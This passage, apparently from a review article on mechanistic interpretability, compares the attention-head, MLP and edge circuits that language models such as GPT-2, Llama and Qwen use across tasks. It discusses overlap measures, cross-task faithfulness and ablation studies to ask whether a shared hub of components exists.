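Merullo and colleagues speculate that the inhibition heads get the right input too late. The content-gatherer heads are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the inhibition heads may run before the information about the pencil is complete. The model cannot run them again for the same token, which limits how much information its middle layers can integrate.

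The mover heads resemble a hub in that different specialists direct them in different tasks. But they write mainly to the prediction, so they are closer to a shared output stage than to a hub that sends information back to the specialists.

### Tasks that share less

The paper's appendix has two further comparisons in GPT-2 Medium that researchers seldom quote. In Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In World Capitals, it completes "The capital of France is". Both circuits include MLP layers as well as heads. The table gives the overlaps Merullo and colleagues reported, the counts for heads alone, and the number of heads that random sets would share.

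| New circuit | Compared with | Components shared | Heads shared | Heads expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Indirect object | 3 of 18 | 3 of 9 | 0.7 |
| Greater-Than | Colored Objects | 4 of 18 | 4 of 9 | 0.7 |
| World Capitals | Both | 4 of 16 | 4 of 7 | 0.5 |

These fractions are not directly comparable with 25 of 32, because they are out of the new circuit alone, while 32 is the number of heads in either circuit. They may also understate the overlap. The searches for the name and color circuits never considered MLP layers as members, so no MLP layer could count as shared. Among heads alone, the overlap is well above chance, though the numbers are small.

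Of the two new circuits, Greater-Than shares three induction heads in the early and middle layers with the older circuits, and it also shares a mover head with Colored Objects. World Capitals shares only mover heads with the older circuits. In this task, they copy the name of the capital from the information stored at "France". Greater-Than and World Capitals have no heads in common, so no attention head belongs to all four circuits. Each circuit still overlaps with some of the others, and each task seems to use a few components from a common set.

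Merullo and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any of these numbers. Researchers have not agreed on a criterion for when a component belongs to a circuit, and a different cut-off or division of the circuit into steps could change the overlap.

Model size may also affect how many important heads two tasks share. In a preliminary check on two larger versions of GPT-2, researchers listed the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on the answer in the name task and in the color task. The two lists had five heads in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, of the ten heads on GPT-2 XL's list for names, four also acted as mover heads in the color task and one as a negative mover head. A larger model may have several heads that can do the same job and rely on different ones in different tasks, so two tasks could share a function without sharing their most important heads.

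### Numerals, number words and months

Two tasks are more likely to share a circuit if the same abstract idea underlies both. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied how GPT-2 Small continues a series of numerals, number words or months. In a typical prompt, Kyle was born in February, Bob in March and Grant in April, and the model has to supply Madison's month. They removed components from the model one at a time and kept those whose removal brought performance below 80% of normal.

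The three circuits share a chain of components. Researchers number heads by layer and place within the layer, counting from zero, so head 4.4 is in the fifth layer. That head attends from one item to another of the same kind if they are in order, so it connects consecutive months but ignores numerals in a random order. Head 7.11 brings information about the series to the last token, and head 9.1 attends to the most recent item and promotes the next one. The MLP layer after head 9.1 performs most of the remaining computation. For most prompts, the researchers could read the right answer from the residual stream only after that layer, and removing the layer reduced performance by more than 90%.

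This helps show what supplies the answer once a model has the task "next item", a question the function-vector experiments left open. Head 9.1 fits the description of a successor head, but Lan and colleagues think it may only support the MLP layer or act as a backup.

They found similar heads in Llama 2 7B. When they removed the attention heads of its sequence circuits and tested it on other problems, the model failed on 96% to 100% of series that go up in steps of 1, 2, 3, 10 or 100, and on 92% to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions. Removing random sets of heads caused failure on 3% to 33%. Sequences and arithmetic may well share heads, but these tests covered only numerical problems, so they don't show whether the model could still do anything else.

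These results can be compared with Wang and colleagues' circuit because both concern GPT-2 Small. Of the five heads Lan and colleagues list as important, only head 0.1 is also in the circuit for names, where it detects repeated tokens. Removing it reduced performance on the three kinds of series by 44% to 79%. Although the head is widely used, it is in the first layer, so it could not integrate the results of other components.

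### One head's job over all text

Research on a few tasks can also give one head several different names. Wang and colleagues classed head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small as a negative mover head. On repeated random tokens, the same head lowers the score of the token that an induction head would predict, so it also counts as an anti-induction head. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, showed that both are cases of one behavior:

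1. Earlier components predict a word that has already occurred in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that word.
3. It lowers the word's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues checked this on a broad sample of web text. They built a restricted version of the head that could do almost nothing except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal. They compared this with the change when they replaced the head's direct contribution with its average:

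share explained = 1 − (change with the restricted head) / (change with the ablated head)

The explanation accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect. This is much better evidence about a head's role than its behavior on one task, because it covers the range of text the model is likely to process. About a quarter of the effect remains unexplained, and McDougall and colleagues do not know exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

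Head 10.7 should appear in the circuit of almost any task in which the model leans toward predicting a word already in the text. Its output depends on the text, as a content-carrying component's would, but it also counteracts what is already in the residual stream, as a component that clears space there would. Removing its direct effect changed the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which suggests that the head does general upkeep. It is in the second-to-last layer and acts mostly on the prediction itself, so it has little opportunity to pass information to later components.

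Copy suppression partly explains why removing the mover heads did so little damage. Once those heads stop predicting "Mary", the negative mover heads suppress that name less, and the correct answer recovers some of its lead. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the recovery to this effect. Removing a shared head can therefore look harmless because the heads that normally counteract it also have a weaker effect.

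Similar heads exist in other models, though the evidence is more limited. McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs in the Pythia models. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) reports a version in small models trained to sort lists, but there the suppressing head runs in parallel with the copying head and cannot receive its output, so it can't be correcting a prediction the copying head has already made. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows three models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters through training on a task with a repeated name. In each trained model, the head that most suppresses the repeated name attends strongly to its second occurrence, much like the negative mover head in GPT-2 Medium. Suppression develops later than copying, which fits a suggestion by McDougall and colleagues that such heads form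 to limit excessive copying.

### Larger and newer models

The original circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small has held up well in that model. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recovered the same three mover heads and head 10.7 in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor. Path patching also remains in use. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) used it to find 38 of 672 heads that together reach an accuracy of 0.89 on an entity-tracking task, compared with 0.34 for random sets of the same size. Neither result measures how many heads different tasks share.

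Evidence of sharing in newer models is clearest when the tasks are nearly the same. The 2025 review *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* describes research that found a single circuit in Gemma 2B for subject-verb agreement in both English and Spanish.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested the name task, induction and factual recall in Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. In Pythia, factual recall and induction were spread over many heads. In the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, removing a single head in the first layer destroyed most of the performance on the name task, as it did for factual recall, though the head removed was not necessarily the same. Venkatesh attributes this to Qwen's architecture, in which several heads share the same keys and values, but concedes that the two families also differ in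 their training.

A bottleneck in the first layer is again a poor candidate for a connective core. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from the middle layers, which did no damage. This shows that the first layer matters more, but not that it does anything specific to names or facts, since removing it might ruin every task. Removing one set of shared values in the larger Qwen model also disables seven heads, so removing "one head" there is a larger change than in GPT-2.

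In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer to repeating Merullo and colleagues' comparison in a larger model. They gave CodeLlama-13B descriptions of objects in boxes and instructions that changed the contents. They used path patching to trace one circuit for an object that the opening description places in a box and another for an object that a later instruction adds. Each circuit has four groups of heads. The early groups tie an object to a box and pass on its position, and the last group finds the object and copies it into the answer.

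The two circuits shared a fair number of heads in the two later groups but very few in the two earlier ones. Tang and colleagues then transferred one group of heads at a time from one circuit to the other to test whether it could perform the same function. The earliest group did best, despite its small overlap. They conclude that shared components do not imply a shared function, or vice versa. In this respect CodeLlama-13B resembles GPT-2 XL, where different heads had similar functions in the two tasks.

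The two circuits also pass positions through functionally equivalent parts of the residual stream. Tang and colleagues identified the directions that carried position for one circuit and found that patching only those directions could change the other circuit's answer just as effectively. The tasks may therefore share a format for passing information as much as a set of heads, and a search that counts only components would miss the shared format.

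*Weight Patching* (2026) reports a similar division in six instruction-following tasks. In all of them, attention heads mostly gather and route information about the instruction, while neurons store the instruction and carry it out. According to the paper, this common organisation "does not imply a universal set of reused local components". Restoring the 2,000 neurons most important for one task usually helped that task more than any of the other five.

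*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) gives somewhat better evidence of a point where information converges. It traces several ways a hint in the prompt can sway a model's choice among lettered options. In each model family, a small set of heads in the middle and late layers is responsible, though the effect is much more spread out in Qwen-14B. Reader heads attend to the hinted letter, and writer heads pass its influence on. In one test, patching three early reader heads reversed 17 of 76 answers that a suggestion had changed. Patching three random heads from the same part of the model reversed 10, but only 3 when the researchers held the writer heads fixed. The writer heads thus collect influence from heads other than the readers, as a hub should. However, every bias compared involves following a hint to an answer.

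## Overlap between automatically found circuits

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so the comparisons in GPT-2 covered only a few tasks. Automatic methods estimate the importance of every connection in a model at once, which makes broader comparisons possible. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) found circuits for ten language tasks in each of five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

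These circuits consist mainly of edges, which are connections from the output of one component to the input of a later one. Because the residual stream lets a component read from all earlier ones, a model with 1,000 components can have about 500,000 edges. A circuit generally contains no more than 5% of them.

### Scoring every edge

Suppose the task is to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a verb that agrees with "keys". The researchers pair this clean prompt with a corrupted one, "The key on the cabinet". They choose a number, m, that measures performance, such as the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones.

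The most direct way to test an edge is to patch in the sender's output from the corrupted prompt and record how far m falls, but this takes a separate run for every edge. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

effect of u → v ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥ m

Here zᵤ is the sender's output on the clean prompt and z′ᵤ its output on the corrupted one. The gradient ∇ᵥ m gives, for each number in the receiver's input, how much m would change if that number rose slightly. The product multiplies each change in the sender's output by the matching entry of the gradient and adds up the results.

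A gradient describes only very small changes, while replacing "keys" with "key" is a large one, and in practice the estimate is often wrong. In 2024, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced an improved version called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It computes the gradient at several points on the straight line between the two prompts' token vectors, x and x′, and averages the results:

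score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/T) Σₖ ∇ᵥ m(x′ + (k/T)(x − x′)), with k = 0, 1, …, T − 1

T is the number of points. Most of them don't correspond to any real text, but averaging over them accounts for how the model's sensitivity changes from one prompt to the other.

Hanna and colleagues averaged each edge's score over 500 examples per task, ranked the edges by absolute score, and kept the smallest number of top edges that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. Because the ranking ignores sign, a circuit can include edges that work against the right answer, such as those from a negative mover head.

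If a component's output is the same on both prompts, z′ᵤ − zᵤ is zero and all its outgoing edges score zero. This helps the search for hubs by keeping the component out of the circuit, even if the model needs it for every task. Components that do general processing can still get in if their outputs differ between the prompts. For example, an MLP layer that helps the model recognize words will have different outputs for "keys" and "key", even if it does nothing specific to grammar.

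### Two measures of similarity

The simplest way to compare two circuits is Jaccard overlap, the number of edges or components they share divided by the number in either. Two random sets of 100 components from a model with 1,000 share 10 on average. Together they have 190 different members, so their overlap is about 0.05. For random circuits that contain fractions p and q of the model, the expected overlap is roughly

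pq / (p + q − pq)

The intersection over union expected by chance is about 0.01 for two circuits with 2% of the edges each, but 0.14 for two circuits with a quarter of the components each. The same overlap can therefore be well above chance for edges but no better than chance for components.

Jaccard overlap is also lower when circuits differ in size. On average, the subject-verb agreement circuits in Hanna and colleagues' study contain 0.71% of a model's edges and the Colored Objects circuits contain 3.00%. Even if a circuit of the first size lay entirely inside one of the second, their overlap would be only 0.24.

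Cross-task faithfulness tests instead whether one task's circuit can perform another task. To apply the circuit for task B to task A, researchers do the following:

1. Run the model on a corrupted prompt for task A and save what every edge carries.
2. Run it on the clean prompt for task A, but replace what every edge outside B's circuit carries with the saved values.
3. Calculate F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀), where m_C is the resulting performance, m₀ is performance on the corrupted prompt, and m is the full model's performance on the clean prompt.

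Only the circuit's list of edges comes from task B. A value of 1 means that this circuit does task A as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it does no better than the model on the corrupted prompt. The value can fall below 0, and it can rise above 1, for example when the circuit omits edges that lower the full model's performance.

Two circuits can have low edge overlap but high faithfulness on each other's tasks if the few edges they share account for most of the performance on both. They can also share many edges but have low faithfulness on each other's tasks because each lacks a few edges that the other task needs.

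Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) report a clear case of the second kind in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found one circuit for addition and another for entity binding, which here means tracking which object is in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The box circuit had 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. They then found a single circuit for an equal mix of the two tasks. Of its edges, 28% were in both original circuits and 15% were in the addition circuit alone. So about two thirds of the edges it shared with the addition circuit were also in the box circuit, even though neither original circuit could do the other's task.

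The mixed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. High faithfulness on two tasks therefore doesn't show that they share a mechanism, since a circuit can contain a separate mechanism for each task.

### Formal and functional language tasks

Hanna and colleagues asked whether language models separate language from thought, as some neuroscientists believe the brain does. In brain scans, a network of regions responds to sentences but not to mathematics or music. Mahowald and colleagues drew a related distinction for language models between formal competence (getting the form of language right) and functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation).

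The five formal tasks were:

- agreement between subject and verb;
- choosing "he" or "she" for a person whose gender the text makes clear;
- choosing "never" rather than "ever" in sentences where only the first is grammatical;
- naming a category, such as "flower" for roses;
- forming the singular or plural of an invented word such as "trult".

The five functional tasks were the name task, Colored Objects, Greater-Than, tracking objects in boxes, and naming a country's capital. The first three are familiar from the hand-traced circuits.

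If the models had a single region for formal language, the circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with the others. The median results do not fit that pattern:

| Pair of tasks | Edge overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

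Almost all the overlaps are larger than would be expected for random edges, but most are small. Formal tasks share only slightly more with each other than with functional ones. The largest overlap, 0.43, is between naming the capital of a country and naming the country of a capital, which are nearly the same task. The name task, Colored Objects and the box task have an average overlap of 0.27. This supports the finding by Merullo and colleagues that the name task and Colored Objects share parts of a mechanism, and extends it to larger models and a third task. The overlap is far below the 78% they found for attention heads in GPT-2 Medium, but the two figures are based on different units and methods, so the difference does not show that larger models share less.

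Cross-task faithfulness makes a divide between formal and functional tasks more plausible. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, the five formal tasks fell into one group, separate from all the functional tasks. They found the same grouping when they built circuits from whole components, or from single dimensions of each component's output, instead of from edges. Among the whole-component circuits, those for verb agreement and for "never" performed each other's tasks fairly well and also transferred to pronouns and invented words.

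The absolute values are better evidence about a shared core than the grouping is. A median of 0.11 means that a typical circuit for one formal task recovers about a ninth of the model's performance on another. These values should be much higher if every circuit contained a small core that accounted for most of the performance on every task. A core might still be necessary for every task but sufficient for none, because each task also needs the specialized components that the core connects. Low cross-task faithfulness is therefore stronger evidence against a core that performs the tasks itself than against one that only links other components.

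Hanna and colleagues' circuits of whole components are harder to interpret. They average about a quarter of the model, much more than the edge circuits, because including a component brings in all its outgoing edges. Most of their overlaps are low too, and two circuits of that size would overlap by 0.14 by chance.

The functional tasks also involve reading and writing language, so their circuits might contain the circuits for formal tasks. To check this, Hanna and colleagues first measured what share of each formal circuit lay inside each functional one. Large circuits of either type contained much of the small ones, but functional circuits did not contain the formal ones as a whole. They then added two tasks without ordinary language, symbolic arithmetic and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks overlapped with the formal circuits by 0.09 on average, close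 to the overlap for functional tasks written in English. The arithmetic circuit, which they traced only in Llama-3 8B, did not share especially many edges with the Greater-Than circuit.

### The MLP backbone

Hanna and colleagues found that all of a model's MLP layers appeared in its circuits for every task. The vast majority of the edges shared by all the circuits also involved MLP layers, mostly connecting one to another, even though the models have far more attention heads than MLP layers. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone".

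The shared edges start and end throughout the depth of the model, not only in early layers, so early processing cannot explain all of them. One hypothesis was that shared parts perform early processing, such as assembling words from pieces, before more specialized parts take over. A circuit includes such common steps because it must run from the input to the prediction. In contrast, comparing brain scans of people reading sentences and lists of invented words cancels out activity that both require, such as seeing letters.

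The backbone meets the first condition for a connective core because it recurs across tasks, but it is much less selective than the core Shanahan described. An MLP layer has thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same layer while depending on different neurons. When Hanna and colleagues divided components into the individual dimensions of their output, overlap between tasks was generally quite low. They also note that researchers disagree about what MLP layers do, with proposals ranging from storing facts to performing calculations for particular tasks.

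Counting an MLP layer as one component may therefore make it look like a hub when it isn't one. Leaving MLP layers out, as the searches for the name and color circuits did, hides any overlap between circuits in those layers.

EAP-IG gives no credit to constant output, so the backbone must carry something that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, though it may only process whatever words the prompt contains. When Hanna and colleagues excluded the backbone, the median overlap between circuits fell only from 0.11 to 0.10, so pairs of tasks must also share edges that are not common to all tasks. They still believe the backbone is the main source of overlap.

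### Language and arithmetic

Two tasks may have similar circuits because they require the same ability or because their prompts contain the same words. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, designed ten tasks to separate these explanations. In one, the model calculates "2 * 1 + 3", and in another it calculates the same expression written in words. In a third, the model is given the numerals and spells out the expression as "two times one plus three" without calculating it. The first two tasks require the same ability but use different vocabulary. The third uses the same expression as the first but requires a different ability.

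The study used EAP-IG to find circuits in five models: three from the Qwen3 family, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In the main comparison, each circuit consisted of the top 2.5% of edges, so the circuits being compared were the same size. The circuits for sums in numerals and sums in words were relatively similar, as were those for spelling out an expression in words and turning words back into numerals. The circuits for computing sums and spelling them out had much less in common, even though the model saw the same expressions in both tasks. Tasks that required the same ability therefore had more similar circuits than tasks that shared only vocabulary.

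The faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B show how far this holds. Each row gives the performance of one circuit on five tasks:

| Circuit for | Sums in numerals | Sums in words | Spelling out | Verb agreement | Pronoun gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
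| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Pronoun gender | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

The circuit for sums written in words solves sums written in numerals as well as the numeral circuit does. Neither circuit contributes to verb agreement or pronouns. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the models process language and arithmetic in largely separate circuits.

Some results in the table fit this conclusion less well. The spelling-out circuit recovers 0.48 on sums in numerals, four fifths of what the circuit for those sums recovers. Kisako and colleagues attribute such results to the circuits' fixed size of 2.5% of the edges, which may be more than spelling out requires. When they kept only enough edges to recover 85% of the model's performance, transfer from the spelling circuits fell, and the separation between language and arithmetic remained clear.

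In Qwen3-8B, the verb agreement circuit recovers 0.24 on sums in numerals, or 40% of what the arithmetic circuit recovers, but the arithmetic circuit recovers nothing on verb agreement. In Gemma-2-2B, the agreement circuit recovers only 0.02 on the same sums, so whatever grammar contributes to arithmetic in Qwen3-8B is not common to all models.

Kisako and colleagues also tested language and arithmetic tasks that seemed most likely to share a mechanism. Both involve nested structure, and some experiments on people suggest that processing one kind of structure affects processing of the other. One task asked which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and the other asked for the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. In Qwen3-8B, each circuit had a faithfulness of less than 0.2 on the other task. The circuits for pronouns and verb agreement scored higher on the arithmetic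 task, at 0.35 and 0.31, which is odd if faithfulness measures a shared ability.

This may be partly due to the scoring. The main experiments score only the first token of the answer, here the "2" in "2 * 5", so a circuit might favor the right number without identifying the right expression. When Kisako and colleagues scored the whole answer, the circuits for verb agreement, pronouns and word categories did worse on this task.

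They suggest that a fairly small set of edges may play a large role in several tasks. This could explain why faithfulness sometimes shows similarities that overlap does not, since a plain count gives such edges no more weight than any others. They compare these possible edges to shared routing components. However, they did not identify the edges or remove them to see which tasks would fail, so the idea is a hypothesis about where hubs might be rather than evidence that a hub exists.

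### Shared components with different connections

Companies and researchers often use language models to grade text, a practice called LLM-as-a-judge. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced the circuits for five kinds of judgment in five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters: how grammatical a sentence is, how similar two sentences are in meaning, whether two sentences are logically consistent, how helpful an answer is, and how positive a review is. They used a method related to EAP-IG that also follows edges from one token position to another.

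In Gemma-3-12B, Feldhus and colleagues kept the 200 highest-scoring edges for each task and compared the edges and the components they connect. The component overlap was 0.61 for grammar and logical consistency, 0.62 for logical consistency and similarity in meaning, and 0.49 for grammar and helpfulness. Edge overlap was only 0.16 to 0.42 across all six pairs of tasks. The tasks seem to use many of the same components but connect them differently.

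This difference matters because Shanahan's connective core consists of hubs and the links among them. If two tasks share components but few edges, the components could be general tools that the model combines differently for each task. They could also be hubs that exchange information with different specialists as the task changes, as an integrating core should. Overall edge overlap cannot distinguish these possibilities, so it would help to compare edges among the shared components separately from edges between those components and the rest of the model. In a core with fixed internal links and changing partners, the first group should recur across tasks and the second should vary.

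The difference between component and edge overlap also depends heavily on the method. When Feldhus and colleagues changed only the rule for calculating gradients, most of the difference disappeared. Edge overlap for the same six pairs rose to between 0.52 and 0.57, and component overlap for the three pairs above was 0.62 to 0.66.

This kind of difference can appear even within one task. Feldhus and colleagues split the data for a task into random halves and traced a circuit on each half, keeping 100 edges. For grammar judgments in Gemma-3-27B, the two circuits had a component overlap of 0.65 but an edge overlap of only 0.34. They think larger models have several equivalent routes through the same components, so different edges score highest on different data. Noise could also explain the gap, since small changes in score can reorder a long list of edges without changing which components are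 important. In either case, a low edge overlap between tasks is weak evidence that the tasks connect their components differently.

### A core for judgment

Feldhus and colleagues also looked for a core shared by a narrower family of tasks. They had each model judge the same material in two formats, as a rating from 1 to 5 and as a label such as yes or no. They named the part common to both circuits the latent evaluator. It is mostly in the middle and late layers. The parts that differ are mostly late attention heads, which turn the judgment into a number or a word. In four of the models, the evaluator consists almost entirely of MLP layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it has nine MLP layers and one head. In Gemma-3-12B, it has four MLP layers and three heads.

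The evaluator appears to encode a judgment that the model uses in several tasks. Feldhus and colleagues averaged the difference between activations for good and bad sentences in the grammar task, then added this difference to the same components while the model rated logical consistency. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average rating rose from 2.75 to 4.94 out of 5. As a control in Gemma-3-12B, they added random directions of the same size. These lowered the ratings in all 20 runs, while the direction from the grammar task raised them. A component that only performed upkeep would be unlikely to contain a direction for "good" that works for both grammar and logic.

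Transfer between formats was much less reliable. Feldhus and colleagues copied the evaluator's activations from a prompt with a five-star rating into a prompt that would otherwise have received a negative label. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the label to positive in at least 99% of cases for logical consistency, similarity and helpfulness. In the other four models, it changed no more than 5% of the labels for logical consistency. They argue that the judgment is still present but that the late heads do not use it in this form. They acknowledge that the evaluator's activations might instead be specific to the format in those cases, which would weaken the claim that the evaluator is a common core.

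Feldhus and colleagues also tested whether the evaluator is specific to judgment. Setting all its components to zero in Qwen2.5-7B reduced accuracy on clinical knowledge questions from 78% to 48%, while zeroing random sets of components of the same size reduced it to 20% on average. In Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the evaluator reduced accuracy from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% for the random sets. They conclude that the evaluator is a separate module in every model except Gemma-3-12B.

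The random sets are a lenient comparison because they can include the earliest MLP layers, and removing the first one alone was harmful in GPT-2 Small. The fall of 30 percentage points on medical questions also suggests that the evaluator in Qwen2.5-7B does more than judge text. Still, among the automatically found circuits, those in Qwen2.5-7B come closest to an integrating core. Several kinds of judgment rely on the same components, which carry a verdict that later heads convert into different formats. But all the tasks involve assessing text, so this would be a core for judging rather than for the model as a whole.

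### Differences within a single task

The overlap between two tasks is easier to interpret when compared with the overlap between two variants of the same task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks: the name task, entity binding, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. The variants changed the wording, the complexity or the kind of item but kept the rule that determines the answer. For example, one variant of the name task had three people instead of two. For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with the top 5% of edges in each of GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out tasks that a model did poorly.

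In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants compared, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant about as well as that variant's own circuit. In 86 pairs, this held in only one direction, and in 7 it held in neither. The median edge overlap was 0.54 for the first group, 0.55 for the second and 0.45 for the third, so edge overlap barely indicates whether two circuits can replace each other.

The box task in Qwen2.5-7B shows that circuits can change gradually across variants of a task. Rai and colleagues made eight variants that differ only in which object in the prompt, from first to eighth, the question is about. Circuits for neighboring positions had an edge overlap of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and eighth positions. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant but only 0.27 on the eighth.

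Feldhus and colleagues found similar variation after prompt changes that a human reader would hardly notice. When they replaced labels in the prompt, such as "Sentence:" with "Input:", and rephrased the question, the resulting circuits had an edge overlap of only 0.42 to 0.56 with the original. The table compares these figures with those for different tasks.

| What differs between the two circuits | Study | Edge overlap |
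|---|---|---|
| Random halves of the same data | Feldhus and colleagues | 0.22–0.78 |
| Labels and phrasing of the prompt | Feldhus and colleagues | 0.42–0.56 |
| Neighboring positions in the box task | Rai and colleagues | 0.60–0.76 |
| First and eighth positions in the box task | Rai and colleagues | 0.41 |
| Country to capital, capital to country | Hanna and colleagues | 0.43 |
| Name task, Colored Objects and box task | Hanna and colleagues | 0.27 |
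| Typical pair of different language tasks | Hanna and colleagues | 0.11 |

The studies used different models and circuit sizes, so small differences between the rows mean little. Circuits for one task often share only about half their edges, so 1 is the wrong standard for overlap between tasks. Compared with one half, the 0.43 for the two capital tasks looks like nearly complete agreement, and the 0.27 for names, colors and boxes looks more substantial than it would alone. The typical pair of language tasks still has a much lower overlap than any of the averages for variants of one task, and unstable measurements probably don't explain all of the difference.

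EAP-IG averages scores over a whole dataset, so a component can appear in the circuits for two tasks even if it matters for only some of the prompts in each. Rai and colleagues propose sorting prompts into groups with similar edge scores before looking for circuits. The circuits from their groups worked on different prompts. Comparing tasks group by group would show whether a supposed hub matters for most of the prompts in each task or only for a few that resemble one another.

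## What breaks when the shared components are removed

Overlap between circuits shows that tasks use the same components, but a model might do just as well without them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed the circuits for six tasks and measured the damage to every task. Their experiment addresses whether two tasks share a component because they work in the same way or because every task needs it, which the comparison of names and colors in GPT-2 Medium left open.

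### Six tasks in five models

The tasks are two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the name task, multiple-choice questions about the color of an object in the prompt, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). Li and Subramani tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B.

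For each of 1,000 training examples per task, they scored every head and MLP layer with EAP-IG and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. A task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of its example circuits. They repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons. The models have about 229,000 to 350,000 neurons, compared with 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP layers in total.

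Examples of the same task use mostly the same components but largely different neurons. In the median case, 89% of an example's component circuit belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 4% for neurons.

Li and Subramani set the outputs of a whole circuit to zero and tested the model on 200 new examples. Removing that much of a model harms it whatever the parts do, so they also removed random sets of the same number of heads and MLP layers from outside the circuit. Accuracy was lower after removing the component circuits than after removing the random sets, and the difference averaged 56% of the model's normal accuracy.

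The addition circuits in both Llama models contain all 28 MLP layers, which leaves none for the random set. Li and Subramani do not explain how they ran this control in such cases.

### The specificity gap

The specificity gap measures how much more a task suffers from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's circuit. For task A, it is

gap(A) = D(A, A) − (1/5) Σ D(A, B), summed over the five other tasks B

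where D(A, B) is the fall in accuracy on task A, in percentage points, after the removal of the circuit for task B. If addition lost 80 points without its own circuit and an average of 50 points without each of the others, its gap would be 30. A gap near zero means that a task needs its own circuit no more than it needs the others.

Li and Subramani also found circuits with relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025. Like EAP-IG, RelP multiplies the change in a component's output by a gradient, but it calculates the gradient only once and uses different rules. A neuron turns its input u into σ(u), where σ is a curved function whose slope can be near zero even when the neuron's output is not. RelP replaces this slope with the ratio σ(u)/u, which it treats as a constant.

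RelP also treats attention weights as fixed. It therefore credits a component for information that later heads copy, but not for changing where those heads attend. In the name circuit, the inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the mover heads attend, so RelP would leave out most of their effect.

The table gives averages over all tasks and models. Extra damage is how much more accuracy is lost than when the random sets are removed, as a share of normal accuracy.

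| Circuits made of | Method | Extra damage | Gap, outputs set to zero | Gap, outputs set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 56% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components | RelP | 11% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 49% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 50% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

With EAP-IG, performance on a task drops about as much when another task's components are removed as when its own are. The neuron circuits are much more task-specific. RelP shows the same contrast. Removing a task's own RelP components does 5.4 points more damage than removing another task's, but this gap comes entirely from the two Gemma models, where it is about 13 points. In the other three models, it is between −1.0 and 1.1. Removing the RelP component circuits also did little more damage than removing random sets, so they may not have been very important to their own tasks.

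A gap near zero is ambiguous, because it also appears when both removals break the model completely. In Gemma 2 2B, removing any of the six EAP-IG circuits switches off most of the 26 MLP layers. The model probably can't do much after that, so its gap of 0.4 points is weak evidence about how its components are divided among the tasks.

The last column of the table helps distinguish a connective core from a power supply. If a component's output is constant, fixing it at its average does no harm. For these circuits, fixing the outputs at their averages did about as much harm as setting them to zero, and the two kinds of damage had a correlation of 0.97 across pairs of tasks. The circuits' contribution must therefore vary with the text. This rules out the simplest kind of upkeep, a constant output, but not upkeep that depends on the words in the prompt.

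### Neurons and features

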